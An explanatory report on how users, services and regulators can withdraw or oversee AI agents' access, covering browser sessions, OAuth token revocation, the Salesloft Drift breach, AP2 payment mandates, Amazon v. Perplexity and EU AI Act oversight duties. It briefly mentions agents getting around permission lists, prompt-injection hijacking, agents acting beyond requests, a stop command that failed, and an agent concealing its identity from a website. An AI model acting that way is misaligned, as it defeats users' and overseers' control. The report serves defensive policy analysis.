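Users of Claude in Chrome give it permission inside the extension, either for one action or by choosing "Always allow actions on this site". The website plays no part in granting permission. It receives clicks from the user's browser, with the user's IP address and cookie.

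Users can easily revoke Claude's permission for any site in the extension's settings, which list the approved sites and a history of permissions. They stay logged in and can carry on without Claude.

However, only the extension enforces this. An agent like OpenClaw, which can run commands on the whole computer, may have no such list or may be able to get around it. The user might then want the website to shut the agent out, but the two share one cookie, so canceling it logs out the user as well. If the user logs back in while the agent still controls the browser, the agent regains access too. A website could try to recognize agents by how they click, but it would sometimes be wrong, and its right to exclude them is disputed.

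Users can avoid the problem by setting up separate access for the agent beforehand. For example, someone could create a second account for the agent and share one calendar with it, then stop sharing the calendar when the job is done. Many banks and shops don't give customers with personal accounts a similar option.

Changes the agent made while logged in also remain after it logs out. An email forwarding rule it set up keeps sending new messages to another address, and an app it connected to the account keeps its own access. Claude needs explicit permission, in every mode, before it changes permission settings or grants authorizations, which is important because a mistake with either could last for months after the session ends.

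### A login stored in the cloud

An agent with its own cloud computer has its own browser and cookies. OpenAI's dots can use saved passwords to sign in to websites if the user approves. The website then receives a login that looks like the same customer using a second device, probably in a data center.

An agent with its own login session is easier to remove than one that works in the user's own browser. Many large websites list the devices where a customer is logged in and let the customer sign out any of them. The user can end the agent's session and keep their own if the site has such a list and the user recognizes the agent's entry.

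The agent may be able to get into an account with either the session cookie or the saved password. If the user signs out the agent's device but leaves the password saved, the agent can ask to sign in again, and a user who has forgotten why they signed it out may approve. If the user changes the password, the agent may stay logged in, because some websites leave existing sessions open after a password change. To be sure of withdrawing access, the user has to remove the saved password and end the session, either at the website or by clearing the cookies in the agent's browser.

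Closing a laptop or deleting an app from a phone does not stop a browser the agent is running in a data center. Files the agent has downloaded to its cloud computer also stay there until the user or the company deletes them.

### A token for a connected app

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without telling it the password. Suppose someone connects a Google calendar to ChatGPT:

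1. ChatGPT sends the user to Google's login page with a scope, the list of things it wants permission to do.
2. The user signs in to Google, reads the list and approves it.
3. Google sends back a one-time code, which OpenAI's servers exchange for an access token and a refresh token.
4. ChatGPT attaches the access token to each request, and Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action.
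5. When the access token expires, often after about an hour, ChatGPT uses the refresh token to get a new one. The user doesn't have to do anything.

Google issued this token to ChatGPT, so Google can tell ChatGPT's requests from the user's. It can therefore refuse the agent's requests while the user continues to use the calendar in another window.

The scope is also a firm limit, so an agent with a read-only scope cannot delete an appointment. But users may have little say in what the scope contains. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells people connecting Google apps to choose "Select all" on Google's screen, because ChatGPT needs every permission it has requested. They can leave out a whole app, such as Gmail, but cannot include it with fewer permissions. ChatGPT's own permission levels can still require it to ask before acting, but OpenAI enforces those levels,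 so they protect users less than a narrow scope would if OpenAI's software failed.

Some connections don't use OAuth. ChatGPT's plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar use an app-specific password, an extra password that an Apple customer creates for a single program. As with a token, the customer can cancel it without changing their main password.

A user can disconnect an account in ChatGPT's settings, which stops future access through it. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, they may also be able to unlink ChatGPT in the other service's settings. Unlinking it there is better if the user no longer trusts the agent or the company behind it, because a service such as Google can reject a token without OpenAI's help.

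Disconnecting one account may not end an agent's access. A user who has connected two Gmail accounts has to disconnect both, and an employer-managed connection can also stay active.

### Why a revoked token may keep working

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as RFC 7009, is the internet's standard for revoking tokens. It describes how an app sends a token to the authorization server that issued it and asks the server to cancel it. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only "should" be able to cancel access tokens.

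The standard is looser about access tokens because services check them in different ways. Some tokens are reference numbers. When an agent presents one, the calendar service checks with the authorization server to see what it allows, so it detects a revocation immediately. Other tokens are self-contained, with the scope and expiry time written into them and protected by a digital signature. The calendar service can check the signature itself, which is faster but doesn't detect a revocation.

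Suppose an agent receives a self-contained access token at 9:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and the user disconnects the agent at 9:05. The authorization server cancels the refresh token, so the agent cannot get a new access token at 10:00. But if a calendar service checks only the old token's signature and expiry time, it will accept that token for another 55 minutes. An agent that performs one action every two seconds could perform 1,650 more actions in that time.

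An app that follows the standard stops using a token once the server confirms the revocation. The 55 minutes matter when the app is faulty or someone else has a copy of the token, which is also when a user most urgently wants to end access.

The service can shorten the delay in several ways:

| How the service handles access tokens | How long a token can work after the user revokes it at 9:05 |
|---|---|
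| Checks only the signature on a 60-minute token | 55 minutes |
| Checks only the signature on a 5-minute token | At most 5 minutes |
| Asks the authorization server about every request | Until the next request |
| Receives a message when someone revokes access | Usually a few seconds |

If users are equally likely to revoke access at any moment, a short-lived token keeps working afterward for half its lifetime on average. That is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and two and a half minutes for a 5-minute one. Shorter lifetimes create more traffic, since an agent that works around the clock would have to renew a 5-minute token 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for a 60-minute one. Checking every request with the authorization server creates even more traffic, and the agent can't use the calendar if that server is down.

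Shared security signals avoid most of this traffic because the authorization server contacts the service only when something has changed. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that develops login standards, publishes a specification for this called the Shared Signals Framework. A companion specification, CAEP, defines the messages, including one that reports a revoked session. In the example, the calendar service would have subscribed to these messages beforehand. Shortly after 9:05, it would receive a signed message about the agent's session, record it, and refuse the agent's next request, even though the token would still have a valid signature and would not expire until 10:00.

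This works only if both companies have set it up and the service can match the message to the agent's token. If the message identifies only the user, the service may have to log out everything that user has connected.

Two details of RFC 7009 could also mislead a user who presses "Disconnect". If the app revokes only its access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the app can then use it to get another access token. The server also reports success when it receives a token that was already invalid, since there is nothing left to cancel. An app that sent the wrong token would therefore get the same response as one that sent the right one. A settings page that shows "Access ended" based on that response could be wrong, so it is worth checking the list of connected apps at the other service.

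### What remains after access ends

Revoking a token or ending a session affects only what the agent can do next. OpenAI warns users that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories. An agent that has lost access to a mailbox may therefore still be able to quote from it.

| What remains | Why it remains | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copied data | The agent has saved it in a conversation, a file or its memory | Delete each copy |
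| Scheduled tasks | The instructions are stored with the agent | Delete the task |
| Helper agents | They may have tokens or sessions of their own | Find and revoke each one |
| Messages already sent | The recipients have them | Send a correction |

Some copies of a user's information are hard to trace. ChatGPT may remember information from a connected app if memory is on, and it can also use that information in web searches. OpenAI may also train its models on app information from customers on personal plans unless they have turned that setting off. Deleting a conversation later might not remove what a model had already learned from it.

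A scheduled task can use only the accounts its owner has connected, so a task that sorts new Gmail messages should stop working when the owner disconnects Gmail. Disconnecting Gmail does not affect the task's other connections, such as Slack. Users can share some tasks, and each recipient gets an independent copy that runs on the recipient's own accounts. If the instructions contain a mistake, it remains in the copies even after the original owner deletes their task.

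How easily a user can withdraw helper agents' access depends largely on how the main agent passed it on. If all the helpers use tokens from one grant, the app can revoke the refresh token, and a server that supports this can then cancel all their tokens together. If a helper has its own login, the user has to know that the helper exists in order to withdraw its access.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

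In August 2025, companies had to revoke access tokens in bulk after thieves used them to steal data. Salesloft held the tokens for its AI chatbot, Drift, which businesses put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. Drift needed the tokens to access its customers' other systems, such as Google Workspace, Slack and Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

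| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole tokens |
| August 8 | They began copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | They read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| August 18 | The last known theft from Salesforce took place |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens |
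| August 28 | Google announced that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and that it had revoked them |

The dates of the original break-in come from *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. The rest come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025).

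The revocation on August 20 disabled every copy of the Salesforce tokens, without anyone having to identify the thieves or ask thousands of employees to change their passwords. Limited grants also contained the damage. In Google Workspace, the thieves could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

But the revocation came 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last known theft. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The thieves had copied large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these separate credentials. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their own records for such credentials and replace every one they found.

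The first round of revocation was also incomplete. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, and the email tokens seem to have stayed valid for about eight more days. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's first alert asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens. A customer who read the alert would have had little reason to check Slack or Google.

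Short-lived access tokens would not have prevented this, because the thieves also had refresh tokens and could get new access tokens when the old ones expired. Attacks with valid tokens often go undetected because the attacker uses only access that the user already has, according to Joshua Wright, a security expert quoted by Krebs on Security. Lodderstedt and colleagues intended their 2013 standard to clean up access that nobody needed any longer, and wrote that it was not in general meant to counter token theft.

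The Drift chatbot answered questions on websites. It did not operate anyone's computer, and its actions did not cause the breach. The breach is relevant to computer-use agents because their makers also keep tokens for many customers in one place. A user who supervised every action of such an agent would not see a theft like this one.

### Purchase mandates

Narrower access limits what a thief or a faulty agent can misuse before someone revokes it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to shopping. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Two of the alliance's working groups are now responsible for standardizing it.

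Under AP2, an agent pays with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorized. There are two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the payment processor and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, how much the agent may pay and to whom.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the details. The user then sees the final order and approves it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this review and approval to happen on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, so that the agent cannot show the user one order and submit another. The signed mandate includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the order. If someone changes the order afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the merchant has to reject it.

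If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate, which sets limits on a purchase that the agent has not found yet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent first has to repeat the request to the user, who confirms it with a fingerprint or a similar check. When the agent finds a match, it creates a closed mandate for that one purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant can require the user to come back and confirm, for instance if the request is too vague.

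The limits can be exact. A sample open mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows the agent to spend up to $200 with one named merchant and expires after an hour. The agent closes it with a $199 purchase. The credential provider would have had to refuse a $201 purchase or a payment to another merchant. A checkout mandate can also specify the item, including a shoe's size. Verifiers must apply the limits with ordinary code, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* tells them to refuse if they don't understand a limit.

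Companies other than the agent's maker enforce these limits, so the limits hold even if the agent loses its instructions or the maker's software fails. A hijacked agent could still request a $2,000 payment, but those companies would decline the request.

The main weakness is that the agent writes the mandate for the user to sign. If the plumber's invoice names a false payee, the agent may copy it into the mandate, and everyone will then enforce the wrong limit. The user would have to notice the mistake on the trusted surface, which they may read no more carefully than other prompts.

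Choosing how long a mandate should last is also hard. AP2 recommends the shortest time in which the agent can complete the task. That might be ten minutes for an invoice, but an agent waiting for the shoes to drop below $100 may need months. For repeated payments, a mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. One sample mandate allows 12 monthly payments, so it could remain in use for about a year.

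AP2's specifications describe how mandates expire but not how a user can cancel one early. The credential provider checks the payment mandate before it releases the means to pay, so the user could presumably ask that company to refuse, or block the card. Either would be much less convenient than canceling the one mandate.

An agent could also try to use one mandate for two purchases. AP2 forbids this unless a merchant or provider has rejected the first attempt or the mandate allows repeated payments. A faulty agent might ignore the rule, and the two merchants might not know about each other's sales. The credential provider could more easily catch the second payment if it keeps a record of the first.

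Version 0.2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum to 100.50. A developer who copied the example might think the limit was about $100 when it was about $1. The opposite mistake, setting the limit higher than intended, would be expensive.

OpenAI avoids giving ChatGPT open-ended authority over some financial transactions. Certain ChatGPT plugins let customers trade assets, but the customer must confirm each trade on a screen controlled by the financial company. OpenAI tells users that a saved app permission "is not standing permission to trade." Confirming each trade takes more effort than granting an open mandate, but it leaves no trading authority to revoke afterwards.

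### The state of the standards

Several OpenID Foundation standards already help control AI agents, but only where services adopt them, and none was designed specifically for agents. The foundation approved the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP as final specifications in September 2025, so a company can use them to revoke an agent's token before it expires. AP2 can use OpenID4VP, the foundation's standard for presenting digital credentials, to obtain the user's signature on a mandate.

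The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to apply such standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project in which systems would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the person it acts for, and record what it does. These measures would address the main problem with shared browser sessions. They also ask the public about basic open questions, such as how to revoke an agent's keys and how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

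According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a demonstration project. In November it was still inviting comments and had published a summary of the responses, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The project will start with agents inside companies, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues say only that later stages could cover individuals' agents, so people who give an agent access to their own bank account may have to wait.

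NIST has made more progress on protecting tokens, and in September it finalized guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing them to attackers (NIST, 2026). In a blog post drawing on the public comments, NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. The Drift breach supports this view, since the thieves used ordinary stolen tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several proposals that deal with agents or revocation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool ask a service to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. This would be useful after a break-in but drastic for removing a single agent. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) covers agents that delegate work to other agents and includes a way to pass a revocation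 on to them. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a different proposal with the same initials, would combine existing OAuth features for use by agents.

All three are drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless someone updates them. The February versions of Parecki's draft and *AAP for OAuth 2.0* were both due to lapse in August. These drafts are only part of the IETF's work. For now, a service that wants to let users remove an agent has to rely on older standards such as RFC 7009.

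### What a usable withdrawal control needs

- The agent should have its own credential, so that the user can remove it and stay logged in. An agent in the user's browser session usually lacks one.
- The user should be able to end access at the service itself, without relying on the agent or its maker. Google can reject ChatGPT's token even if OpenAI's software fails to give it up.
- The control should close every way back in. For an agent with a cloud computer, that includes the saved password as well as the cookie.
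- Withdrawal should take effect within seconds, or the screen should state how long it will take. A user who revokes a 60-minute token at minute 5 needs to know about the other 55.
- The control should list what will remain, such as the memories, files and scheduled tasks that ChatGPT keeps after a user disconnects an app.
- The company should tell users promptly if someone else may have used the access, and which services to check. Drift's customers first heard only of a "security issue".
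- Access should expire by itself when the job is done, like the one-hour mandate in AP2's example, because users will forget to withdraw it.

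## Amazon v. Perplexity and who may shut an agent out

A website may want to block an agent that its own customer has authorized. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this issue since November 2025. Their dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon while logged in to the customer's account.

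### From a request to a lawsuit

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents to shop in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). In the appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes the core of the dispute as the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with every request to identify itself. A label showing when the Assistant was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to include that information. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label.

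Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorized computer access, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney had indicated beforehand that the decision was close.

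The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was breaking the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed."

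### Whose permission the law requires

Congress wrote the CFAA in the 1980s to stop people from breaking into computers. To win, Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Customers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had forbidden it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Chesney found Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorization, regardless of what the customers had allowed.

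Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it caused promotional messages to go out to its users' Facebook friends. The company carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. In *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the law firm Jones Day takes this to mean that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins.

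The appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whose permission counts in Comet's case. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court considered the Assistant a tool that the customer had used to access Amazon's computers.

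Another reason Smith gives is that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favor. Amazon's interpretation could also have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

The ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* points out that the ruling covers cases in which the user's browser, rather than the developer's servers, communicates with the website. OpenAI's dots have their own computers in the cloud, so a machine under OpenAI's control would contact the shop directly. A court might find that arrangement closer to *Power Ventures*, although the purchase would look much the same to the customer.

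Other facts could change the result for Comet too. Smith left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it could reopen the question. The ruling was also only a prediction about who would win, made to decide whether a temporary ban was justified.

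### Security, openness and the right to an assistant

Amazon's security argument is plausible in principle. The Assistant sends screenshots from inside customers' accounts to another company, and an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could misuse whatever the account allows. But Amazon's evidence was weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had addressed them anyway.

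Amazon's argument about openness is better because it doesn't depend on Comet being dangerous. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

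Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor," according to Customer Experience Dive. It argues that customers may have software shop for them, just as they may ask a human assistant to do it. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. It also says Amazon logins stay on customers' own devices (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

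Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute because it has its own AI shopping tools, one of which buys products from other companies' websites. If every shop could veto its customers' tools, it could shut out those that ignored its ads or resisted its manipulative designs. Operator avoided most of the manipulative designs in Tang and colleagues' tests, so excluding an agent can remove some protection for the customer.

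The comparison with Safari is less convincing. Safari fills in a form for a purchase the customer has chosen, while an agent may choose the product. Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what its user directs, but agents do take actions their users never asked for. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

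### How a website recognizes an agent

A website can't limit or exclude an agent until it can tell the agent's requests from its customers'. The oldest way to limit or exclude automated visitors is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the ones it doesn't want and the pages they should avoid. Amazon used this file in August 2025 to restrict software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. But software can ignore the file, and a website can only list visitors that have a user-agent name. Muse didn't have one, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

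An agent can identify itself in the user-agent string, but any program can send any label, including that of an ordinary browser. A website can also look for signs such as unusually regular clicks or a network address in a data center. This is hard to do accurately when most visitors are people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from agents, and its software flags 90% of the agent visits but also 1% of the human ones. It would flag 9,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people. Detection also costs money. Chesney found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including many hours of staff time on tools to detect and block it.

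ChatGPT agent identifies itself more reliably, by signing its requests. OpenAI keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details of each request, such as the website's address and the time, and sends the signature with the request. The website uses the public key to check the signature. If it is valid, the request came from software with OpenAI's secret key, and nobody has altered the signed details. Another program could copy the agent's label but could not produce a valid signature without the secret key.

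The signature identifies the agent's maker, but it doesn't show what the user asked for or whether they approved the purchase. A missing signature proves little, since both people and undeclared agents send unsigned requests. Signing is harder for an agent like Comet's, which works through a browser on the user's computer, because someone could copy a secret key stored there.

The larger problem is that identification makes an agent easier to block. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself but misses some that don't, it rewards concealment. Developers would have more reason to cooperate if shops gave identified agents some access, for example by letting them search and fill a basket but not place the order.

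### The website as a second check

A website can have information that neither the agent nor its maker has. In the case of the plumber's invoice, the bank's records show whether the user has paid that account number before. The bank could detect that the number was new, even if the agent's prompt didn't show it, and hold the payment until the user confirmed.

Many websites already ask questions before risky steps, but the questions are meant for a person. An agent operating the browser may click "Continue" on a bank's warning without the user ever seeing it. A bank that recognized the agent could send the question to the user's phone instead. This works only if the agent can't answer messages on the phone and the user reads the question. Users are more likely to read it if the bank asks only about new accounts.

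Recognizing agents would also help after they have acted. A shop could mark the orders an agent had placed, so that the customer would know which ones to review. It could also shut out the agent without logging out the customer.

Amazon instead excluded Muse. This prevents Muse from making mistakes on Amazon, but it leaves the customer no say in what the agent may do there. Whether a website makes a good second check on an agent depends on the website's interests. A bank that has to refund some fraud victims has good reason to stop a suspicious payment, but a shop that slips extra items into the basket can hardly be relied on to warn the customer about them.

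### Who answers for an unread approval

The appeals court treated the customer as the one who accesses Amazon, which protected Perplexity from one kind of claim. It did not decide who pays if the Assistant buys the wrong thing. Smith expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that covers negligence, and finds "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents like this one.

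Suppose a user approves an agent's order for a $900 non-refundable hotel room without noticing that the dates are wrong. The hotel can probably keep the money. US contract law generally holds people to terms they had a fair chance to read, even if they didn't read them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, software can also form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

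The user might then try to recover the loss from the agent's maker. If the prompt clearly showed the dates, the maker could argue that the user made the decision. That argument would be much weaker if the prompt showed only "Book the hotel?" Even if the dates were clear, the user could point to evidence, such as Anthropic's experiment, that people often approve harmful actions when prompted. A company that knows this and still relies on a prompt as its main safeguard may be careless, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

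A website may also hold customers responsible for using an agent. Smith notes that the ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its user terms of service. Someone who sends Muse to shop there may be breaking terms they accepted without reading. Amazon could presumably suspend the account, and the customer, not Meta, would lose access.

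## What the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework ask of human oversight

US courts have said little about who pays when a user approves an agent's mistake without reading the prompt. Some governments have tried to prevent such mistakes by setting out what human oversight should involve. The EU's AI Act will require oversight for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals specifically with agents.

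### Which agents the EU rules cover

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its general rules for AI systems apply to them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Whether an agent needs human oversight under the Act depends mainly on whether its purpose makes it high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk.

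A city office might use an agent to process housing benefit applications submitted through a web form. The agent opens each application, compares the stated income with tax records, and recommends whether to award the benefit. A case worker makes the final decision. This agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act, but an agent that an applicant uses at home to fill in the same form is not, although the two may click on many of the same fields.

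The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that show where the line falls:

| What the AI system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefits | High-risk |
| Flags applications so that a person can investigate possible fraud | High-risk |
| Answers a case worker's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Summarizes medical reports that the case worker must also review | Exempt |
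| Translates applications written in a foreign language | Exempt |
| Uses anonymized data to suggest and pre-fill applications for suitable services | Not covered |

In each of the first three cases, the system is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that a provider, the company that develops a system, can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. Exemptions are mostly for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the decision. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the category either. If one agent translates an application and another recommends refusing it, the draft treats them as a single system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

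Most personal assistants fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules because tasks like paying a plumber or ordering groceries are not on its list of high-risk uses. Their users also have no duty to oversee them. The Act places that duty on "deployers", which excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity", according to the definition quoted by the German engineering association VDE. Assistants must still comply with the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and, if they interact with people or generate content, its transparency rules.

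However, some general-purpose agents could count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing suggested otherwise. OpenAI's description of dots as "built to handle everything" might count against the company under this test. If dots were classed as high-risk, OpenAI would have to design them for effective oversight, but people using them privately would still have no duty to oversee them.

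None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed that year, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the draft guidelines, public authorities have until August 2030 to make certain systems already in use comply.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by the time of the update. Providers therefore have to work out much of what effective oversight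 means from the Act's wording.

### Article 14 and the benefits agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

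Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. The benefits agent's provider might warn that the agent often misjudges irregular income, such as seasonal wages. A case worker could then look closely at applications from fruit pickers. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would not help the case worker decide which applications to check.

Checking applications one at a time may not be enough. If the tax website changes its layout, the agent might start reading income before tax as income after tax. Each refusal would look normal, but the daily number of refusals would jump. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar on oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. A group there that studied recruitment software concluded that overseers need to watch both overall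 performance and individual results. The benefits office would also need to watch both.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five points because people can be warned and still miss errors, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did. It might be more effective to have the case worker calculate the applicant's income before seeing the agent's recommendation. That would make it harder to copy the agent's answer, but would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

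Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent marks an application "income not confirmed", this could mean that the tax records contradict the applicant, that they contain no entry for a recent immigrant, or that the tax website was down. Only the first is a reason to suspect a false statement. The agent should specify which of these it found and show the record it used.

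The fourth point is the power to disregard, override or reverse the output. The case worker needs a way to reject a recommendation and to reopen a refusal already sent. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a page of justification, a busy worker has a reason to accept. Reversal may also come too late for an applicant who has already lost a home over unpaid rent.

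Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or use a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". Stopping has to work even when typed commands fail, as Summer Yue's did. The safe state is harder to define. If someone stops the benefits agent halfway through a batch of 40, one application might be marked closed although nobody has decided it. Returning all unfinished applications to a manual queue would be safer, if the office has enough staff to process them. The recruitment group at Dagstuhl also found it hard to define a safe state for systems that don't operate in real time.

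These points cover all four of Passi and Singh's requirements: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no limit on how many decisions one person may review. When a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for other decisions, such as refusing someone benefits.

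### The duty to assign competent people

As the deployer, the city office has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A case worker therefore needs to know the benefit rules as well as the software, and must be free to reject a recommendation without asking a manager each time.

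Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and sets no maximum caseload. A worker who reviews 210 recommendations in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to open the tax record and read the application. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job. That seems the better reading, since a trained person without time to check the recommendations can't provide effective oversight.

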